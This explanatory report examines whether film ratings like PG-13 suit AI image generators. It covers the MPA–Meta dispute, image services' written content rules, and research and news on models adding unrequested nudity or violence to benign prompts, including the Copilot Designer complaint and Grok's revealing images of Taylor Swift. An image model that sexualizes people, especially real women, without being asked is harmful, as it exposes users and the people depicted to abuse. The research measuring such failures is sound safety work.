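This does not prove that the raters became more lenient. The association's rule allows frequent violence at PG-13 if it is not also realistic, and the researchers counted how often guns appeared without scoring how graphic the scenes were. A shot from a *Star Wars* blaster counted the same as a realistic killing. Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson observed that PG-13 films increasingly leave out the blood and suffering that gunfire causes. The head of the ratings board similarly defended comic-book violence as "neither graphic nor brutal".

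Studios may simply have put more shooting into films while staying within the written limit. PG-13 films made up less than a third of the top 30 in 1985–87 and more than half in 2013–15, while the R-rated share fell from 40% to 23%. Whether raters or studios were mainly responsible, films with the same rating came to include much more gunfire. A service that promises PG-13 pictures could therefore still produce one of a bloodless shooting.

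The evidence is more limited for films in general, and even more limited for their effects. The Christian Science Monitor's *PG-13 gun violence surpasses R-rated movies* points out that the 2013 study covered only the most popular films and did not record whether a scene presented its violence as wrong. Patrick Markey, a psychologist at Villanova University, told Newsday at the time that no evidence linked the trend in films to real-world violence.

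A later Annenberg Public Policy Center study, *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies*, did find a statistical connection. Gun use in popular films rose by about 200% between 2000 and 2021, closely tracking the use of guns in killings among people aged 15 to 24. National trends can rise together for many reasons, so this does not show that films caused any killings. Because the study combined all ratings, it also cannot show whether PG-13 films kept changing after 2015.

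### Why the rating fits single images badly

Some of the association's limits apply easily to a single picture. Exposed organs, torture and explicit sex go beyond PG-13 whether they appear in one frame or 20 minutes of film. Milder pictures are harder to judge because the rules for them depend on features that only a film has.

Many of the key words in the description of PG-13 are about time. Nudity is "brief or infrequent", violence is not "pervasive", and blood isn't shown for long. A still picture has no duration, so there is no obvious way to decide whether its nudity is brief. Raters may accept two seconds of bare breasts in a two-hour film, but a generated picture of the same moment stays on the screen for as long as the viewer wants.

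A generated picture also comes without a story. If a film showed a soldier standing over a body, the audience would know whether he had killed the man or found him, and whether the film treated the death as a triumph or a tragedy. Raters can take this into account because they have watched the whole film. Someone judging a generated picture of the same scene has only the picture and perhaps the prompt, which may not be enough to show what the scene means.

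The film system also relies on people watching each film before its release. The association charges from $800 for a short to $27,000 for the most expensive features, and it usually issues a rating within a day of the screening. No image service could spend that much time and money on each picture, so services rely mainly on automatic classifiers. Approving one picture also would not cover the next one generated from the same prompt, just as a film's rating does not cover a new version of the film.

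A filmmaker who disagrees with a rating gets an explanation and can ask for a hearing. The association's appeals board hears only film producers and distributors, so users of an image service cannot ask it to decide whether a blocked picture was within PG-13, and parents cannot ask it to rule on a picture the service allowed.

The association does review some still images. Studios must submit every poster, billboard and online advertisement for a rated film before using it. Reviewers approve each advertisement for a particular place, based on who is likely to see it there, rather than giving it a PG-13 rating. A poster that suits a theater lobby might not suit a bus shelter outside a school. An image service couldn't apply this test because it usually doesn't know where its user will post a picture.

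PG-13 also serves a different purpose in film than in an image service. In film, it gives parents information about a finished work, and a studio is free to release something stronger under another rating. An image service that adopts PG-13 as its content limit applies that limit to everyone, including adults making pictures for themselves.

### The dispute with Meta

Similar differences led to a dispute over Meta's Instagram. On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that the automatic content settings for Instagram's Teen Accounts would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". It also applied the idea to the AI tools it offers teenagers. The association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, objected the same day.

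The Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) gives the dates that followed:

- October 28, 2025: the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop.
- November 6: Rivkin set out the association's objections in *The Washington Post*.
- December 19: Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added a disclaimer.
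- March 31, 2026: the two sides announced a settlement, which took effect on April 15.

The association was worried that parents would confuse two different systems. Its raters watch professionally made films in full, while Instagram has to sort an enormous number of user posts, which the association does not rate. It also had a brand to protect, because PG-13 is a registered trademark and the association's rules forbid companies from giving themselves a rating.

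Meta used the term because families already knew it. The company said it had compared its policies with the criteria for 13+ films and with feedback from parents, then updated them. The association's own survey, carried out during the dispute, supports the point about familiarity: 85% of parents said they were very or extremely familiar with the ratings. Most parents can therefore learn more at a glance from the term than from a page of content rules.

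Some critics thought the objection was silly, and there is a reasonable case for that view. People have for years described jokes, parties and books as "PG-13" without thinking a panel had rated them. The association also publishes its criteria so that parents can understand them, and a company that follows those criteria might fairly want to say so.

But a company that makes this comparison in public is asking parents to trust its filters, unlike someone who calls a joke PG-13. Parents' trust in film ratings depends on both the criteria and the procedure for applying them. A parent who hears that an account is PG-13 could reasonably assume that someone has checked what it shows. The original wording was therefore more misleading about how Meta checked posts than about which posts it meant to allow.

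The settlement addressed that problem by changing how Meta described its settings. Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 and to include a disclaimer stating that the association had not helped to write, approve or apply the settings, and that the experience might differ from a film rating. Meta said the policies themselves would stay the same.

The agreement binds only the association and Meta. The association considers any unauthorized use of its rating symbols to be trademark infringement, but it mentions no court ruling in its account of the dispute. It therefore remains an open legal question whether an image service may describe its own content limit as PG-13 without permission.

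## What limits do image services set in their written rules?

Midjourney's terms of service still describe its content limit as PG-13, while its more detailed community guidelines now use the label "Safe For Work." The guidelines are stricter than the PG-13 film rating on blood and nudity, though not on everything.

Other large companies mostly describe the content they ban without mentioning film ratings. OpenAI once required pictures to be G-rated, and Elon Musk has compared the limit on his company's image generator to an R rating.

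### From PG-13 to "Safe For Work"

In April 2024, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* required all content to be PG-13. By June 2026, Midjourney had changed the requirement to "Safe For Work". Both times, it said the rule was meant to keep the platform "accessible and welcoming to the broadest number of users".

The rules under the label changed much less. Both versions ban gore and adult content and define them with nearly the same examples. One small change replaced "deformed bodies" with "mutilated bodies". The older wording could have covered a portrait of someone born with a facial difference. The newer version also explicitly bans sexualizing children, disinformation, and pictures of real people that someone could use to harass them.

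Midjourney does not explain the new label. It kept PG-13 in the terms of service that took effect on May 27, 2026, eight weeks after Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced a settlement of their dispute over PG-13. That dispute fell within the same two years, so Midjourney may have wanted to avoid a similar complaint, but a company worried about the trademark would probably have removed PG-13 from its terms of service too.

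The new label, "Safe For Work", may describe the rules better. Midjourney counts people on toilets as adult content, for example. Such a picture could be awkward on an office screen, but it would not by itself push a film beyond PG-13. But no organization decides what is safe for work, so users have only Midjourney's own examples to go by, whereas the association publishes detailed criteria for PG-13.

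### What Midjourney counts as gore and adult content

The current guidelines define the two main categories by listing examples:

- **Gore:** detached body parts, severed limbs, mutilated bodies, cannibalism, blood, pestilence, and violence such as shooting or bombing someone.
- **Adult content:** nudity, sexual organs, sexualized imagery, fetishes, and people in showers or on toilets.

A PG-13 film can contain some blood and brief, non-sexual nudity. Midjourney's rules against blood and nudity don't say that a small amount is acceptable. Read literally, they apply to a nosebleed and to most gunfights, which are common in PG-13 films. They also apply to a nude in a museum, because they make no exception for art.

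Hard drugs usually get a film an R rating, but Midjourney does not list drug use among the things a picture may not show. Its ban on making images "for illegal activity" concerns what the user is doing rather than what the picture contains. A picture of hard drug use could therefore go beyond PG-13 without matching any of Midjourney's examples, although a moderator might still find it disturbing.

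Neither version of the guidelines names self-harm. A picture of a fresh injury would fall under the ban on blood. A bloodless picture that makes suicide look attractive or encourages extreme weight loss would fall only under broader wording, such as the request to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content". Midjourney adds that its list is not exhaustive and that it may act against users who violate the "spirit" of the guidelines. This lets moderators deal with unanticipated pictures but makes the limit harder for users to predict.

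Midjourney's rules apply to every picture, including those that users make in private or later delete. Its stated reason for the rules, keeping the platform welcoming, doesn't explain why they cover pictures that nobody else sees. The company may have other reasons, such as protecting the person who made the picture, but it does not state them.

### How five other companies write their rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit particular harmful uses but contain no general ban on nudity or gore. They set a stricter limit for minors, who must not see graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. OpenAI takes the same approach in its separate guidance on making images and videos.

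Google splits its rules between two documents. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers what users may not do, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describes what Google's own system should not produce.

Microsoft has a content policy specifically for Image Creator, the image service in its Bing search engine. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, sets the policy for the Grok chatbot and its image generator, Grok Imagine. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and announced the latest name change in October 2026, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

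| Company | Nudity and sexual content | Violence and gore | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; minors must not see graphic sexual content | Bans using its services for violence; minors must not see graphic violence | Bans promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Google | Aims to avoid pornography, explicit sexual acts and explicit views of sexual body parts | Aims to avoid gratuitous violence and "excessive blood, gore or injuries" | Aims to avoid instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; users must not facilitate self-harm |
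| Microsoft | Bans adult content | Bans graphic violence and gore | Bans content that encourages, glorifies or gives instructions for self-injury or suicide |
| SpaceXSI | Bans undressing real people, pornographic likenesses and sexualizing children | No general ban on blood or gore | Bans promoting critical harm to human life, including the user's own |

Google's limits depend heavily on judgment. It does not say how much blood is "excessive", but says it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific purposes, which could allow a surgical picture in a textbook or a painting of a battle. Microsoft is stricter in places, banning any content that depicts an act of terrorism and stating no exception for history or news.

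Companies whose rules mention self-harm mostly ban encouraging it or giving instructions for it, rather than every picture of it. The film association's guide has no explicit test for encouragement or instruction.

Adobe comes closest to a film rating. Its policy on violence and gore covers content on its services generally, and it defines mild, moderate and graphic levels of each:

| Level | Violence | Gore |
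|---|---|---|
| Mild | Non-graphic cartoon, fantasy or science-fiction violence and fights | Minimal blood, no dead bodies |
| Moderate | Does not dwell on pain or injury and is not prolonged | Large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, surface-level wounds |
| Graphic | Staged or fictional death or serious injury in graphic detail | Realistic, extensive depictions of blood, wounds or mutilation |

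Adobe never permits graphic violence. It bars graphic gore, and moderate violence combined with moderate gore, from highly visible areas, but may allow either where a service can hide it behind a mature-content warning. It can make exceptions for documentary and educational material, and it considers whether a picture is fine art or relates to a news event. Adobe can therefore treat a picture on a public front page differently from the same picture in a restricted area, which Midjourney's rules do not do. But the word "prolonged" in Adobe's rules is as hard to apply to a still picture as the time-based wording of PG-13.

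Published rules also leave out some of the detail that companies use internally. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, it used an automatic grader to check each picture for policy violations in categories that included violence and sexual content. The system card doesn't specify what counted as a violation in either category, and adult users can't tell from the usage policies how much blood OpenAI's checks will allow.

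### Five pictures judged by four standards

The differences are easier to see with specific pictures. Suppose an adult asks for the following five, none of which shows a real person:

1. A soldier with blood on his face and uniform but no open wound.
2. A marble statue of a nude woman in a non-sexual pose.
3. A man in a shower, visible only from the shoulders up.
4. A woman firing a gun at a man, with no blood.
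5. A forearm with healed scars from self-harm.

| Picture | PG-13 film | Midjourney | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodied soldier | Probably within the limit | Banned as blood | Acceptable unless the blood is "excessive" | No rule against it |
| Nude statue | Within the limit | Banned as nudity | Acceptable | No rule against it |
| Man in a shower | Within the limit | Banned by name | Acceptable | No rule against it |
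| Shooting | Within the limit | Banned by name | Acceptable unless gratuitous or sensational | No rule against it |
| Scarred forearm | Probably within the limit | Unclear | Acceptable | Acceptable unless it promotes self-harm |

Four of the five pictures would probably be allowed in a PG-13 film but break Midjourney's rules as written. The contrast is clearest for the picture of the man in the shower, because it shows no nudity. A Midjourney moderator might allow the statue because it respects the spirit of the rules, but the written rules don't guarantee this.

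Small changes would alter some of these results. If the soldier had an open wound that filled the frame, the picture would fall under an R rating, and Google would be more likely to consider it excessive. If the user were 15, OpenAI would also have to decide whether the soldier or the shooting counted as graphic violence. If the man in the shower were a real person who had not agreed to the picture, OpenAI's bans on non-consensual intimate content and deceptive likenesses could apply.

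Midjourney's rules are hardest to apply to the scarred forearm, because healed scars are not blood, nudity or violence, but some viewers would find them disturbing. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the picture promotes self-harm, so an ordinary portrait of someone with scars should be allowed.

These limits come from reading the written rules, and the services may behave differently. Midjourney warns in its guidelines that a prompt can break the rules even if the automatic filter lets it through.

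### "G-rated" and "R-rated" image generators

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's first widely known image service, initially limited users to G-rated images, a stricter limit than Midjourney's and the mildest film rating. In 2022, when OpenAI had given access to a small group of people, its content policy prohibited images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm", according to Bogdana Rakova, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation.

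The policy then listed 11 kinds of banned content. Film raters also consider some of these, such as sexual content and violence, but not others, such as spam and deception. A picture of a politician giving a speech could be suitable for a small child and still break the rule on political content.

Rakova found the policy difficult to use. A friend with access entered a prompt for her that mentioned "environmental degradation", and the service warned that the prompt might violate the policy but did not identify the category. Rakova wondered whether politics, deception or just the word "degradation" had triggered the filter. The G label could not have helped her work this out, because film raters do not object to pictures of pollution.

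OpenAI later dropped the label and loosened its limits. In 2025, Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at the company, argued that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, according to The Decoder. Earlier rules had blocked requests to make a person in a picture heavier, but OpenAI came to think these refusals wrongly implied that being heavy was offensive. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang also defended changing the rules in response to how people use the service.

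In a post on his social network, X, on March 12, 2026, Musk announced a looser limit: "If it’s allowed in an R-rated movie, it’s allowed in Grok Imagine". Netflix Junkie quoted the post in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* and interpreted it as allowing certain types of nudity. Musk's statement is broader, since R-rated films can also contain gore, torture and hard drugs.

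When xAI introduced Grok Imagine in July 2025, one of its employees said that videos had a "spicy mode that can do nudity" (Time, 2025). New Zealand's Classification Office, the government body that classifies films and other publications, describes Spicy Mode as a paid option for making partially nude and sexually suggestive content.

The SpaceXSI acceptable use policy that took effect five months after Musk's post does not mention film ratings, and it conflicts with the post in at least one respect. A film about a real singer can include a sex scene and receive an R, but the policy forbids users from altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context. Unlike film actors, who have agreed to take part, a person shown in a generated picture may not know that it exists. The company needs a separate rule because an R rating does not address that difference.

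### Minimum ages and app-store ratings

Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to be at least 13, or older in countries with a higher minimum age for agreeing to online services. A parent or guardian must accept the terms for teenagers who are too young to do so themselves. The PG-13 film rating uses the same age but does not exclude younger children.

A PG-13 limit therefore suits Midjourney's stated audience reasonably well. An R-rated limit is much harder to reconcile with Grok's minimum age, which is also 13, because anyone under 17 needs to be with an adult to see an R-rated film in a theater. In its FAQ, xAI asks only that users aged 13 to 17 have a parent's permission and that the parent agree to the terms. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, found that xAI asked new Grok users for a birth date but did not enforce the permission rule.

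Parents may look at an app store's age rating instead. In 2025, Apple rated the Grok app suitable for 12-year-olds, according to Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*, an article from a Christian advocacy group. That was a year below the minimum age set by Grok's developer. A single rating also covers everything in an app, so parents can't tell from it what the image generator will produce. The Daily Citizen article, for example, was mainly about a sexualized chat character rather than pictures.

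An app store rating may not cover the image service. *Midjourney*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says people use Midjourney through its website or Discord, a chat app. An app store's rating for Discord applies only to Discord, and a website has no store rating. The guide lists Midjourney as 13+, but this is Midjourney's own minimum age, and the regulator says it has not assessed the service.

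App stores can also impose limits. In January 2026, Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from its store, according to an NBC News report cited by Social Media Today. Apple told US senators that xAI had not done enough to stop the app from creating nude or sexualized deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. A threat of removal can put more pressure on a company than an age rating because removal affects every user of the app.

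### A rule, an aim or a promise

The term "PG-13" leaves unclear who is responsible for keeping a picture within the limit. "Do not create gore" is a rule for users. Midjourney treats a violation as a breach of contract and can warn or ban the user. But a user can follow the rule and still receive a picture that exceeds the limit. Midjourney acknowledges that this happens occasionally and asks users to delete such pictures themselves.

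Midjourney writes in its terms that it "tries to make its Services PG-13 and family friendly". This describes the company's aim, so one bloody picture does not prove that the company failed to try. The two descriptions also conflict somewhat, because "family friendly" suggests that parents need not worry, while PG-13 is a warning to them.

Google's guidelines list what Gemini "should not generate", but Google also concedes that Gemini may sometimes break them. Google says this can happen because Gemini produces new and different responses each time and its training data has limits. A separate policy on prohibited uses sets out users' duties, which makes it easier to distinguish what Google asks of users from what it aims to achieve itself.

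Midjourney aims to keep its pictures PG-13 but explicitly does not guarantee that they will be suitable. Such a guarantee would give parents grounds for complaint if their children saw unsuitable pictures. The company warns that the technology "does not always work as expected" and limits its total liability to what the customer paid during the 12 months before a claim. Parents who let a teenager use the service accept responsibility for what the teenager does there.

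## Why do harmless prompts sometimes produce harmful images?

A text-to-image model can add nudity or violence that nobody requested. It may link an innocent word with sexual or violent pictures, take a word in the wrong sense, or add unsuitable details where a prompt is vague. Chance also affects which runs produce harmful images. In two 2026 tests without filters, roughly 1% of the images from harmless prompts were sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe, but the risk is much higher for some innocent words.

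### What a model learns to associate with a word

If most of the training images captioned with a word are pornographic, a model will tend to produce nudity when that word appears in a prompt, whatever the user meant.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) links nudity in generated images to nudity in the training data. The study used harmless two-word phrases made of a nationality and the word "body". Of the 100 images in Stable Diffusion's training collection that most closely matched the Japanese version, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When the researchers generated 100 images for each country, Japan had the highest rate of nudity, at more than 75%, compared with an average of 35%.

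The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images before training, which weakened the bias, but Schramowski and colleagues still found it. Researchers still use these phrases to test defenses. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes them as "linguistically benign" but known to produce nudity reliably.

Artists' names can carry similar associations. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts with sexual keywords, including indirect ones, mostly about art. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 kept producing sexual content even when the researchers added "with clothes" to the prompt. The newer SDXL produced safe images that plausibly matched all 29 indirect prompts, so a model can keep an artist's style without the nudity.

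A controlled experiment complicates this explanation. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same small model on image collections that were between 0% and 9.6% unsafe. As the unsafe share of the training images increased, the share of unsafe output on adversarial prompts rose from 18.3% to 29.2%. On 1,000 safe prompts, it showed no such rise and stayed between 0.5% and 1.5%, which the researchers attribute to classifier error.

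Both findings can be true. Harmful associations come from particular words, and a set of 1,000 safe prompts may contain few of those words. A test of that size would also miss a small increase, such as one from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A model can also produce unsafe images without having been trained on any. Friedrich and colleagues discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, but 13.6% of the resulting model's output on their mostly adversarial test was still unsafe. They think the model combines elements that are harmless separately. For example, a model that has learned what sleeping people and spilled red paint look like could combine them into an image that resembles a corpse.

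### Vague prompts and double meanings

A vague prompt leaves more for the model to invent. *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (2023) used this by asking for pictures of a man or a woman "holding an item" and recording which objects appeared. Each pair of prompts used the same starting noise, so any difference between the two pictures came from the wording.

The details a model adds can also be violent. *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) describes a blood-spattered picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced when asked for a person venting frustration. The prompt didn't say how the person was venting, and the model added an injury. Attribution maps, which estimate how strongly each word influenced each part of a picture, linked the blood mainly to the word "frustration".

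Attribution maps do not always show which word in a prompt caused a harmful image. The prompt "black gay man" produced a shirtless man, and the maps did not identify the word responsible. Hao and colleagues therefore changed one word at a time and kept the seed fixed. Changing the race made little difference, but changing the sexual orientation made the images much less sexual. This is good evidence about one prompt and one model, but it does not show how often such prompts produce harmful images.

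In another of their examples, the prompt was for a completely normal human hand with nothing wrong with it, and the model produced a violent image. The word "wrong" may have made the model more likely to depict an injury, even though the prompt negated it.

A harmless prompt can also produce a harmful image when one of its words has two meanings. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) used the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Adding "and a ball" to the prompt moved the pictures toward the sports meaning. The ambiguity is riskier with a word like "shoot", which can refer to photography or gunfire. A short prompt may not contain enough context to show which one the user wants.

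### Why a prompt fails on some runs only

A prompt containing a risky word can produce an unsafe image on one run and a safe one on another, because each run starts from different noise. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts, most of them adversarial, 16 times each on a model trained without flagged images. Of these prompts, 57% produced no unsafe images, 40% produced them on some runs and 2% produced them on every run.

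The prompts also differed greatly in risk. About 15.6% of all the images were unsafe. If every prompt had carried that risk, only about 7% of them would have produced 16 safe images in a row (0.844¹⁶ ≈ 0.07), but 57% did. A minority of prompts therefore caused most of the failures.

### Measuring harm amplification

Hao and colleagues introduced the term "harm amplification" for cases in which an image is more harmful than its prompt. They define it with a formula:

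H(i) > H(t) + τ

H(i) is the harm score of the image, H(t) is the harm score of the prompt, and τ is a margin that the people responsible for a product choose. If the margin is 0.2, a prompt that scores 0.1 and produces an image that scores 0.6 counts as amplification. A prompt that scores 0.9 and produces an image that scores 0.95 does not, even though that image is more harmful, because the user asked for something harmful.

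The formula needs comparable scores for words and pictures, which are hard to obtain. Hao and colleagues tried three approaches:

- **Distribution thresholds:** They generated four images for each of 497,157 prompts from in-house testing and sorted the prompts into five groups by harm score. An image counted as amplification if its score was above roughly the 95th percentile for its prompt's group.
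- **Bucket flip:** They sorted prompts and images into the same five levels of harm. An image counted if its level was higher than its prompt's.
- **Shared embedding:** They used CLIP, a model that represents text and pictures in the same numerical space, to compare each prompt and image with 15 words for a kind of harm. An image counted if it was closer to those words than its prompt was, by more than a set margin.

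They checked the methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find failures in image models. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. A pair counted as true amplification if a larger share of raters found harm in the image than in the prompt.

| Method | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
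|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution thresholds | 86.4% | 98.5% | 46.0% | 83.1% |
| Bucket flip | 91.0% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| Shared embedding | 58.5% | 92.0% | 32.2% | 56.6% |

The first two methods detect sexual amplification well, but all three detect violent amplification poorly. With distribution thresholds, more than half of the cases flagged as violent amplification were false alarms. Hao and colleagues suggest that the violence classifiers were less accurate or that the raters' labels were less consistent.

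In the same contest images, sexual amplification was significantly more common in pictures of women than of men. Violent amplification did not differ significantly between the two.

This evidence doesn't show how often harmless prompts produce harmful images in ordinary use. Contestants were looking for failures, so the contest images contain unusually many of them. The distribution method can't measure the rate either, because about 5% of images fall above a 95th-percentile threshold however safe the model is.

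Harm amplification is also different from breaking a content limit. A picture can be slightly bloodier than its mild prompt called for and still be within PG-13. If a prompt asks for extreme violence, the picture can go far beyond PG-13 without any amplification.

### The I2P test and neutral descriptions of women

The best-known early test of this problem is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues published with their work on nationalities. It contains 4,703 prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated ten images from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

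Perspective, an automatic tool for rating text, classified only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues rightly concluded that blocking "bad" words would not reliably prevent harmful images. But the other 98.5% of prompts were not necessarily harmless, because Perspective's toxicity score mainly measures rude or abusive language, and a user can describe a gory battle politely.

The 39% figure also overstates the risk to an ordinary user. The researchers found the prompts by searching a public gallery for 26 harmful words and phrases, so they selected prompts likely to produce harmful images. Their classifiers also wrongly flagged roughly 9% of harmless images. If the classifiers caught every harmful image, the true rate would be about 33%.

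Studies of how models depict women used much more neutral prompts. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for images of women from different places without mentioning clothes or poses. A classifier scored how "sexy" each image was on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 for women from the UK and 0.63 for Latin American women.

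The pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasized the body. Some requests for pictures of Latin American women triggered Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which returned a black square even though the requests were not sexual.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models can still sexualize people whom a prompt describes neutrally. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers trained on "safe for work" images. The prompts described people's looks, such as their eye color or nose shape. Sixty young social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the images, and 22% contained explicit content.

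Unflattering descriptions, such as "a wide nose", produced more sexualized images of men, women and non-binary people. For women, neutral descriptions scored about half a point lower than unflattering ones on this study's six-point scale, although the 2023 results might suggest that neutral descriptions of women are the riskiest kind of prompt.

The method probably raised the 22% figure. The prompts asked for full-length photographs, which show more of the body than headshots do. For half of the images, a language model first expanded the description and may have added its own details. Its instructions were meant to stop it from refusing. Raters also scored nudity and sexualized appearance on a single scale, so a revealing dress could have raised an image's score.

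Giakoumoglou and colleagues found much lower rates with news captions. People rated 250 images, and the researchers also ran automatic classifiers on every image generated from an unchanged caption. OpenAI's classifier flagged sexual content in 0.2% of the images from AbsoluteReality and in almost none from the other four models. It flagged violence in 0.1% to 0.8% of images, depending on the model, while Amazon's classifier flagged it in 1.4% to 2.3%. When harmful images are this rare, the choice of classifier can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model.

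| Study | Models | Prompts | Images counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Users' prompts found through harmful search terms | 39% |
| Dinkar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite | Descriptions of people's looks | 22% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Seven versions of a small research model | Safe prompts | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Unchanged news captions | 0.8% sexual, 0.4% violent |

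The difference between 39% and 1% comes largely from the prompts and the definitions of harm, so the table is not evidence that models have become safer. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, mostly with adversarial prompts, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. The rate for nudity stayed flat while the rates for self-harm and hate rose steeply, perhaps because developers filter nudity more carefully. Better models also follow harmful instructions more closely, so this trend is weak evidence about harmless prompts.

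### The complaint about Copilot Designer

Hosted services have also added harmful content to images for innocent prompts. On March 6, 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Copilot Designer, the company's image service, could add harmful content "despite a benign request from the user". In his example, which The Durango Herald quotes, some of the pictures for the prompt "car accident" included a sexually objectified woman.

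Jones said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the service until it had better safeguards, but that the company had refused. He then asked it to warn users about the risk and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to adults only, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. WHDH, a Boston television station, reports that he also criticized Microsoft for marketing the service as safe for children.

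Microsoft responded that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting them. Jones had already tried to raise the matter inside the company. According to Windows Central, he also wrote to the board, asking it to investigate decisions by Microsoft's legal department, which he said had told him to delete a public post about the problem. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed to the Associated Press that it had received his letter but declined to comment further (Fortune, 2024).

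The car accident example resembles the failures that researchers found in open-weight models. The prompt doesn't mention people, and a plausible but unproven explanation is that the model added women because advertising photographs often pair them with cars. Jones described what he saw "in some of the pictures" without giving a rate, so his complaint doesn't establish how common the failure was.

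His request about the age rating did not depend on how often such images appeared. An "Everyone" rating signals to parents that an app is suitable for young children, and even an occasional sexualized picture is hard to reconcile with that.

### The August 2025 report about Grok

On August 5, 2025, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, had produced a topless video of the singer Taylor Swift the first time Weatherbed used it. Many headlines said the tool had done this without a prompt or without being asked. For example, The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) used the words "no prompt needed".

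According to The Jerusalem Post, Weatherbed asked the tool for images of Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival. It produced more than 30 still images, many of them showing Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed chose one in which Swift was dressed and selected "spicy" from four video settings. The resulting video showed Swift taking off most of her clothes.

The still images are the clearer case of harm amplification, because Weatherbed had not requested revealing clothes in her prompt or through any setting. The video is harder to classify. Her prompt did not mention nudity, and RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence, quotes her as saying she had not "specifically" asked the tool to undress Swift. But she had chosen a setting that an xAI employee had publicly described as able to produce nudity. A harm score based only on her written prompt would not account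 for that setting.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor who helped draft a British ban on pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that this was misogyny "by design", according to Firstpost. The "spicy" setting supports her view, because xAI deliberately offered a way to make pictures more sexual. But the report does not show whether xAI meant the setting to undress real people or failed to prevent it.

Elon Musk, who ran xAI, did not comment publicly on the report at the time. He spent the day promoting Grok Imagine and encouraging people to share what they made with it, according to The Star.

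### How rare failures add up

Even a low failure rate affects many people when a service produces enough images. Take the 0.8% of images from unchanged news captions that contained sexual content. Suppose that a service has the same failure rate, returns four images for each prompt, and that each image fails independently of the others. The chance that a prompt produces at least one such image is:

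1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴ ≈ 3.2%

Only the 0.8% was measured, and it comes from two images out of 250. One was mild and the other moderate, so it is also an assumption that both would break a PG-13 limit. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%, which would put the share of prompts with at least one sexual image between 0.4% and 11%.

The four images from a prompt probably don't fail independently, because failures cluster in risky prompts. In the most extreme case, 0.8% of prompts would produce four sexual images each and the rest would produce none. If an average of 0.8% of images fail, the share of prompts that produce at least one sexual image should therefore be between 0.8% and 3.2%.

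A service with good filters could do far better. As a hypothetical example, if only one image in 100,000 broke the limit and the service made ten million images a day, it would still show users about 100 such images a day, or 36,500 a year.

An individual user who made 20 images a day on the same service would wait nearly 14 years, on average, for a harmful one. Most users would therefore never have seen one, even though the company received complaints every day. This is one reason a company might decline, as Midjourney does, to guarantee that its images will be suitable.

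Such a low failure rate is also difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that fewer than one image in 100,000 breaks the limit, a tester would need to check about 300,000 images from typical prompts and find no failures. An automatic classifier could check that many, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless images, people would have to review about 3,000 false alarms.

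## How do services enforce a content limit?

Image services enforce a content limit by combining safeguards on the training data, the prompt, the model, the finished picture and the user's account. Each safeguard works with incomplete information. For example, a prompt filter runs before the picture exists, and an image classifier may check the picture without access to the prompt.

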